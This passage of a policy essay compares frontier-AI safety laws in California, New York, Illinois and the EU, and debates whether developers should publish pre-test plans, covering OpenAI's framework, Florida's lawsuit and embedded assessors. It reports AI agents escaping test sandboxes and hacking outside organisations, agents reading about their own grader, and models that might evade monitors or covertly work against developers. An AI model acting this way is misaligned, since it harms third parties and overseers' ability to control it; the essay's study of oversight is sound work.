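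The New York office that administers the law can make rules, and may consider requiring further reports or publications, including that companies send it their frameworks. It might be able to get more information about testing through such rules without a new statute, although the law does not mention pre-test plans. A company also needs the office's agreement to provide internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California the company decides.

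Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the state enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a disclosure statement like New York's from 2027 and a safety framework from 2028.

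From 2028, Illinois will also make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, but the final law does not. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, checks whether the company has followed its framework, and assesses whether the company has given real authority to the senior staff responsible for the framework.

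An audit like this could find that a company tested its models without a safeguard it had promised. The auditor could fault the company for not writing a pre-test plan only if the company had promised one in its framework. Because audits are yearly, a finding might come many months after the test.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act can require a developer to tell the authorities about a particular model earlier than any of the three American state laws does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends.

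Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories write a safety and security framework, which the law firm Kennedys points out should cover models in development as well as those on the market or in use. They must finish the framework within four weeks after the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

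The Code also calls for lighter evaluations at set points over a model's life, including during development. The company has to complete the full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market. It then describes the results and its safeguards in a model report for the European AI Office.

The Act is unclear about how it applies to a model that only staff use or that will never be sold. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market, yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development. Companies that signed the Code have promised to follow it, but a company that has not signed could argue that the Act does not cover its unreleased models.

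This table shows what would be due at each stage, including under the vetoed bill.

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Written protocol, security measures and a means of shutdown | New York and Illinois: company details on file, with nothing about safety | Notice to the Commission, if the developer already knows the model will reach the threshold |
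| Training and testing | The protocol applies | A standing framework, but no document for the particular run | Framework within four weeks of the notice; lighter evaluations at set points |
| Internal use | Risk assessment and safeguards before any use beyond training and evaluation | Review before extensive use; summaries to officials about every three months | Coverage unclear; signatories describe such use in the model report |
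| Release | Signed statement of compliance within 30 days | Transparency report by the day of release | Full risk assessment and model report |
| Every year | Independent audit | Review of the framework; in Illinois, also an independent audit | Review of the framework |

The laws also differ in who sees the documents and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
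|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Officials who receive reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and, for some reports, the Attorney General | European AI Office |
| What the company publishes | Framework and transparency report | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
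| What it may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

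In all three states, a company that redacts a document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

The EU's fines are the only ones likely to worry a large developer. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue. But the Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

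### Where the regimes agree

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to writing a single report meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. It was published in April, before Illinois passed its law. According to the guide, all three jurisdictions require developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use, and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risk.

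The agreement is clearest between California and New York, where the wording is nearly identical. Delaney and colleagues concede that the EU rules are less clear, but point to several relevant passages in the Code. Its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. Signatories must protect against insider threats, which include a model trying to copy itself out of the company. They must also state in the model report whether they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

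California and New York set no minimum standard for the plan. A company only has to describe its approach and then follow it, so a plan that promises little is easy to comply with. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard based on the questions a detective might ask. For each model, the developer looks for means, motive and opportunity, both for the model to misbehave and for insiders to misuse it.

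For misbehaviour by the model, evidence about means includes scores on tests of hacking and research ability. Evidence about motive includes past reward hacking and the model's behaviour in staged situations where it could misbehave. Evidence about opportunity includes the model's permissions, the monitoring around it and security test results. A developer could consider all three before a first test. It would know most about opportunity, because it builds the test environment itself, and least about motive.

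The guide also calls for a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This is better than a fixed schedule. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. If summaries came every three months, those six weeks could fall between two summaries. Officials would then first learn of the model from the announcement, when the riskiest tests might already be over.

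### How OpenAI turned the duties into a document

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is the company's safety framework under Californian law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it as OpenAI's own policy on the most serious risks.

The new document covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework. It uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, which are far below the framework's threshold for severe harm. It also adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, to the risks OpenAI assesses.

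For most of these risks, OpenAI sets three tiers of capability. In the second tier for loss of control, a model can reliably avoid detection, even when somebody monitors its written reasoning. In the third, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. Developers could use these tiers in a pre-test plan to define when monitoring is no longer enough, but OpenAI describes most of the tiers as exploratory.

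OpenAI's framework covers internal models only "in some cases", with respect to the risk that a model gets around oversight. California's law requires companies to address catastrophic risk from internal use *including* that risk, which suggests that there are others, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help design a weapon. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI describes screening its staff and limiting their access to models, but it does not say which internal uses the framework covers.

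OpenAI's timing follows the law's emphasis on release. The company promises a set of evaluations before deployment, while its wider risk assessment "may" take place during development. If the remaining risk is acceptable, it can approve the model for further development, internal use and deployment. It records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate them. Those conditions would be valuable in a pre-test plan because staff could use them to decide when to stop.

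OpenAI also states that it runs its models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. Before 2026, this statement would only have described good practice. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for failing to follow its framework, so the statement may now be enforceable. The July agents had sandboxes and were not supposed to reach the internet, so OpenAI could argue that it built the barrier it described, even though the barrier failed. A court would also have to decide whether the framework covered that evaluation. One drawback of enforcing promises that companies write for themselves is that it gives them a reason to write vaguer ones.

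### Proposals for earlier duties

Belfield would have the law apply earlier, before a training run begins, in three steps. Companies would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. As models became more dangerous, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment covering expected capabilities, security arrangements and evaluation plans. This could be a safety case, and independent assessors could comment on it. Eventually, each run might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do.

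To enforce this, governments could make access to large numbers of advanced AI chips depend on compliance. Belfield expects little extra burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each only once or twice a year, and they already plan such runs carefully. This reasoning seems right for a notice and fairly convincing for a risk assessment. It is less convincing for approval, because a regulator that took three months to decide would delay even a carefully planned run.

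Belfield's scheme also relies on computing power as a sign of danger. He acknowledges that the scheme would be much less compelling if larger runs stopped producing better models, or if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power. Because models now gain so much capability after pre-training, approval at the start would need to be followed by at least one more check before reinforcement learning.

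The main federal step in 2026 was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois will also require an auditor, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring the Accord's auditor provision.

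In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier AI development. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own, according to Infocom. Altman and Brockman want common standards that would require a company to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each set limit of capability. At the first limit, the company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do. They argue that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. They do not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

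This would set the deadline before the model has the ability in question, which is when a pre-test plan needs it. The difficulty is measuring how close a model is to the limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Developers can track perplexity during pre-training, so it could give an early warning. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking during reinforcement learning with little sign of this in its perplexity, and the developer would need another measure to know that its proof was due.

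## Should the plans be made public?

Companies keep most plans for individual runs private, and few people want them published in full. METR has pressed developers to be more open about unreleased models, but it accepted in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that they need not share everything, because transparency sometimes weakens security. People disagree about which parts to publish, how soon, and who should read the rest.

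### Checking conduct against promises

In January 2025, Haydn Belfield argued for openness in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* He proposed that companies announce before training which internal teams and outside bodies will test a model, what support the testers will get and how many weeks they will have. Anyone could later compare the announcement with what happened and ask, for example, why a company that announced eight weeks of outside testing allowed only two.

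Outsiders already check published frameworks this way. Obsolete compared versions of Anthropic's framework and found that the company had abandoned a promise about ASL-4, and SaferAI could score twelve companies only because their policies were public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Grades like these can reward a company for writing well about safety. In the month the index came out, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations.

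The objection is that readers can compare a plan only with conduct they can see. If a company wrote that its agents would have no internet access, outsiders couldn't tell whether the sandbox had leaked until a victim noticed. Even investigators with inside access struggle. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the researchers who examined the July break-in had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Someone with the plan but no transcripts could check far less. Publication is most useful for promises that outsiders can check, such as giving independent testers a certain amount of time or telling a victim by a set deadline.

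### Finding the gaps

Publishing a plan would also let specialists look for flaws in it. Outsiders do find things that companies miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The later exercise at OpenAI had similar results. But both companies had invited the testers in and let them attack real systems, so these results are good arguments for outside review but rather weak ones for publishing the plan.

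Much of the detail is better shared with a company's own staff than with the public. Under OpenAI's guidelines, one colleague is assigned to dissent, but hundreds of others know something about the tools, graders and networks that a run depends on. If every engineer had been able to read a plan stating that the agents must work independently, the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May 2026 might have recognised it as a breach. The company could still restrict the parts that a disloyal employee could misuse.

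Belfield also expects openness to spread good practice between companies. For example, he thinks that if one company publicly committed to an uplift study, others might try to match it. An uplift study is a controlled trial of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and it costs more than an automated test but produces better evidence. Rivals that shared such information privately could face problems under competition law. Belfield considers this much less of a problem if they publish the information or give it to a government.

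The companies could have learned from one another in 2026, since several of their incidents involved misconfigured test environments. It's less clear that publishing the plans would have helped. A plan written before a test describes how the environment is supposed to work, so a competitor would usually learn more from the report on what went wrong.

### People who bear the risk

Outsiders such as Hugging Face and the Australian health system never consented to the risk, so they have a fairly strong moral claim to know about it. OpenAI accepts at least the general idea. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said, "People want to know AI is being developed safely", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

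Companies have told the public about only a small part of what happened. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*, Florida's attorney general has cited reports of tens of thousands of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Many of these may be trivial, since the total will be high if a company counts every blocked attempt. Outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

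Still, it is hard to see how a plan for a hacking test on somebody else's computers would have helped Hugging Face. It needed a phone call when the agents arrived. The claimed right to know therefore supports fast warnings and public incident reports more than it supports publishing the plan. A company should, however, publish its deadline for warning victims, because they are the people who can tell whether it met that deadline.

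Governments could do more if they had advance notice of powerful new models. Belfield recalls that they used to learn of one from the company's blog post, and he worries that a government caught by surprise might overreact. With some warning, an AI safety institute can keep staff free for testing, and a cyber agency can help protect the data centre against spies. He says schools and job centres could prepare too. His hope for schools and job centres seems optimistic, because the date of a training run is a poor guide to when, or whether, the public will get the model; OpenAI, for example, finished GPT-6.1 Astra and then shelved it.

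A company and officials could do all this in private. Belfield wants some of it made public because many of the organizations that have preparations to make are outside the security services and would never see a confidential file.

### Attackers and competitors

A good pre-test plan lists the defences, what they have in common and how often they fail, which would be very useful to a thief. Belfield proposes publishing the conclusion and restricting the details. A company would state publicly that its security was good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which measures it had taken.

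Publicity weakens some defences less than others. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Containment can come close to this standard, because a computer with no physical connection to any network stays disconnected when an attacker reads about it. Monitoring can't, because an agent or employee who knows what a monitor looks for can try to avoid detection. A company that refuses to describe even the outline of its containment may be protecting a weak design, but it has good reason to keep secret what its monitors miss.

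Companies have objected most strongly on grounds of commercial secrecy. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. Some of this concern is legitimate. Training methods are worth a lot of money, and a rival could learn from a list of RL tasks what the next product will be good at.

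But the Seoul commitments allow such secrecy only where the commercial harm would be disproportionate, and many parts of a plan would reveal almost nothing of value to a competitor. For example, a competitor gains no commercial advantage from knowing that a developer will stop a run after the first confirmed escape, or that the developer's head of safety has to approve the restart. Companies that cite trade secrets should have to say which part of the document contains them.

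### Tests that models can read about

A test described online today may be in the training data of the next model that takes it. If the model has seen the questions, its score will overstate its ability. Even if it has only read about the test's purpose, it may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

The July agents did not need to be trained on published material to use it. They got their mistaken idea of ExploitGym's grader from reading about the benchmark online. An agent with access to a published plan could read the plan for its own test, including how many suspicious actions would trigger a pause.

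Developers can avoid most of this by publishing what a test is for and keeping the tasks private. But when the tester is an outsider, the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights and the tester doesn't want to hand over the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) that dealt with both concerns. AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run the test. The encrypted questions and Google's model weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can prove which program it is running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run.

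The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and questions from an existing set of safety prompts. A test in which hundreds of agents use tools for days would be much harder to keep confidential. Still, the pilot weakens the claim that outside testing must expose either the test questions or the model's weights.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Lawyers have another reason to be cautious about publication. A plaintiff can quote anything a company publishes about the risks of its tests, and a company that fears being quoted will write vaguely. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI is a good test of this argument.

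Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, after his office reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party.

His motion relies heavily on the company's own words. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists some of them. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he thought broader interventions were required. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong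 case" that people could keep control of them. In the passage quoted by WLRN, Uthmeier's office also teased OpenAI about its calls for regulation, telling the company it was "answering your cry for help".

The fear has a basis. OpenAI's leaders spoke frankly about danger, and within weeks a state was using their remarks to try to stop the company's work. A written plan could hurt a company more than a speech. For example, a plaintiff's lawyer could read aloud that the hypothetical developer expected 40 escape attempts and went ahead.

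But Florida's original complaint criticizes OpenAI mainly for saying too little. The attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. According to Orlando Weekly, the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", and the state's reply begins "Not so." A lawyer who advised OpenAI to replace precise statements with soothing ones would be helping plaintiffs make this kind of claim. Publishing an honest estimate of the remaining risk would help the company answer a charge of concealment, although it might weaken its defense against a charge of negligence.

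Keeping the plan private protects a company less in a lawsuit than it seems to. The Florida Attorney General's Office states in its complaint that it knows OpenAI's public statements first-hand and alleges the rest on "information and belief", so published statements are the easiest to use. But each side in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so a confidential plan may still reach the courtroom later. A company could fully avoid this risk only by not writing a plan, which would be far worse for safety than leaving one unpublished.

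Legislators could reduce that temptation by requiring the plan. They could also protect honest forecasts, as American securities law protects some predictions that companies make to investors.

OpenAI kept publishing after the motion, describing its monitoring in October and its layers of protection in November. But that's only two months at one company, which was under heavy public pressure to explain itself, and nobody outside knows what its lawyers removed. The motion also shows only what a state will argue. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* notes that the decision to grant it was up to the judge, and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order under the consumer law Uthmeier cites would have force outside Florida.

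California sued OpenAI too, in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those incidents are probably a bigger legal problem for OpenAI than the wording of its safety documents.

### False comfort

Newsom's fear that laws could create a false sense of security also applies to published plans. A long, technical document with a number at the end looks like protection to people who cannot judge whether the number means anything. The Nimrod's safety case falsely reassured even professionals.

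A bad plan is just as reassuring to the people who approve it when it is secret, and secrecy keeps it from readers who might object. Publication can mislead the public if the company releases a polished summary and nobody independent has seen the rest. Whoever publishes a summary should therefore say who has read the full version and whether they agreed with it.

### What a company could share before a run

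Belfield discusses eight kinds of information that a company could release before a frontier training run, without sorting them into public and secret. He mostly asks companies to weigh the harm against the benefit when the objection to release is commercial, but for security objections he would give the full details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government.

| Information | What outsiders could do with it | Reason for holding back | Who might see it |
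|---|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Keep testers free, prepare public services | Rivals could guess the release date and try to beat it | The public, if the benefit outweighs the commercial harm |
| Expected computing power | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold, estimate emissions | Reveals costs and likely performance | The same |
| Description of the pre-training data | Look for signs of dangerous abilities, for example if the data include biological sequences | Datasets are valuable, and details could prompt copyright claims | The same |
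| Expected capability, and whether it nears a risk threshold | Prepare for the model, and later check the forecast | Reveals likely performance | The same |
| How the company will monitor the model during training | See that someone is watching for surprises | Could expose weaknesses to attackers | The public, without the sensitive details |
| Data centre: location, owner, energy source, size | Know that no run is secret, assess threats to the site | Could attract attacks, reveals costs | The public where safe, governments in full |
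| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Judge the risk of theft, offer help | Could help thieves | The public: whether it is sufficient. Governments: the measures |
| Who will test the model, with what support and for how long | Check later that it happened | Very little | The public |

The table's first four items are more informative together than separately, because researchers have found regular relationships between computing power, the amount of data and a model's performance. If a company's figures don't fit these relationships, somebody can ask why. The size of the data centre allows a similar check. Suppose the invented developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The chips would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer had announced a run of 10²⁶ operations,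 either most of the chips would be doing something else or the run would be about three times as large as announced.

Belfield is sceptical about some of the secrecy. He argues that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power is too large to make economic sense for much besides frontier training, so its purpose will be fairly obvious, and satellites can photograph its gas turbines. This argument may be getting a little out of date, because companies now also need large data centres to run their models for customers.

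A company could also comply with the list while revealing very little. OpenAI described the training data of its o3 and o4-mini models as "diverse datasets" that included public information from the internet, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero on disclosing how it had acquired the data.

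The bigger problem for planning a test is that the list mostly describes what goes into a training run. It doesn't include how many agents will work at once, what tools they will have or what would make the company stop. Someone who knew all eight items in June 2026 would still not have known that OpenAI was about to run hacking evaluations without its reasoning monitors, because the item on monitoring covers only training.

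In June 2025, METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* addressed the wider question of what outsiders need to know. After the July break-in, METR outlined what questions outside researchers should answer when investigating an incident, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

Under Belfield's method of separating conclusions from sensitive details, the public part of a pre-test plan would include the scope of the tests, the limit on acceptable risk, the conditions for stopping, the positions of the people who can stop or restart a run, and the deadline for warning victims. Reviewers under a duty of confidentiality would see the network diagrams, the evidence on how often monitors miss things, and the tasks. A company might reasonably leave exact trigger levels out of the public part, in case an agent reads them.

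### Ways to publish part of a plan

The simplest arrangement is a public summary with a confidential annex, which is roughly what the British government proposed in 2023. It works if the summary is faithful, but only people who have read both documents can judge whether it is. The American state laws require companies to describe what they remove, which helps readers notice a large omission but not learn what was omitted.

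Delayed publication suits information that is dangerous only for a while. Security researchers routinely give a company time to repair a flaw before they announce it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors similarly include time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. But a company can keep finding reasons to wait, so it should commit to a publication date when it writes the plan.

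A company that delays publishing its plan could make the delay more trustworthy by publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan before the test. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a different code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. When the company releases the plan months later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody rewrote the forecasts after seeing the results. This would give outsiders much of the benefit of a trial register without revealing anything early. The check works only if the company eventually releases the whole file it hashed. A redacted copy would have a different hash, so the company should hash the public and confidential parts separately.

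Disclosing plans only to the government protects secrets best, provided the government can protect them. Officials can also compare reports from several companies and notice when two are making the same mistake. But journalists and people harmed by a system can't see the plans. The government also needs staff who can understand the plans, because disclosure achieves little if no one there reads them.

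The remaining option is for outside assessors to read the confidential material and report publicly on what they can. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, looking at the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally between mid-February and mid-March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins by stating that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. A single sentence like this lets readers know whether anything important is missing without revealing what it is.

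Assessors who hold such information also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Each additional reader of a full plan gives attackers another chance to steal it, which is a reason to share it with only a few carefully chosen assessors.

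### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
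| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

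The assessors get considerably more access than outside testers usually do. Depending on the task, OpenAI offers them unreleased models, versions saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with staff. Transluce will read models' unedited reasoning and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace.

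OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. It approves the Transluce staff who will work there, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

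Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right, and will publish a list of what it asked for and which requests OpenAI declined. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant more requests, since a report that it refused to show its monitoring records could damage the company more than the records themselves.

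According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and no explanation can make up for that restriction. The board committee will get the full findings, but the public will get only those about released models. If Transluce found a problem in an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, its public report could not mention the problem.

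### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics objected at once that this was not the access Altman had described. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

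This matters because much of what an assessor needs to know is not in any formal document. A safety case would not record why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, but the messages they sent each other might. An employee who wanted to raise a concern about such a decision with an assessor would also have to accept that the company would find out. OpenAI's staff have reason to be careful. According to Mowshowitz, the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had improperly shared information in an outside collaboration.

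One of the three, Mikita Balesni, writes that in his last week at the company he saw outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made the promise in public, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. These points are sensible for a pilot, but they don't show that the company kept Altman's promise. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

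OpenAI presents the assessments as part of what it agreed to in a different commitment, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. He thinks the company seems to be backing away from its September pledge, because it has said nothing about it. Still, he calls the assessors good choices and is glad the work is happening. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, considers METR's assignment extremely narrow but the collaborations a reasonable first step.

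Mother Jones goes further and argues that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation has the final say over much of its scope. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) By that standard, hardly any outside review of an AI company has been independent, including METR's, because no law gives assessors a right of access. They have to accept a company's conditions or go without access. They can still reject conditions that would let the company hide a refusal, and Apollo and Transluce seem to have managed that.

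Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo and METR may find that a model misbehaved, and Transluce may find that an evaluation was poor, but nobody is assigned to read what the company promised in the safety case for a run and check whether it kept those promises. That would be a smaller job than searching for hidden misalignment, and it wouldn't require access to every Slack conversation. An assessor would need the plan as it stood before the run, the record of alerts and pauses, and permission to publish the findings.
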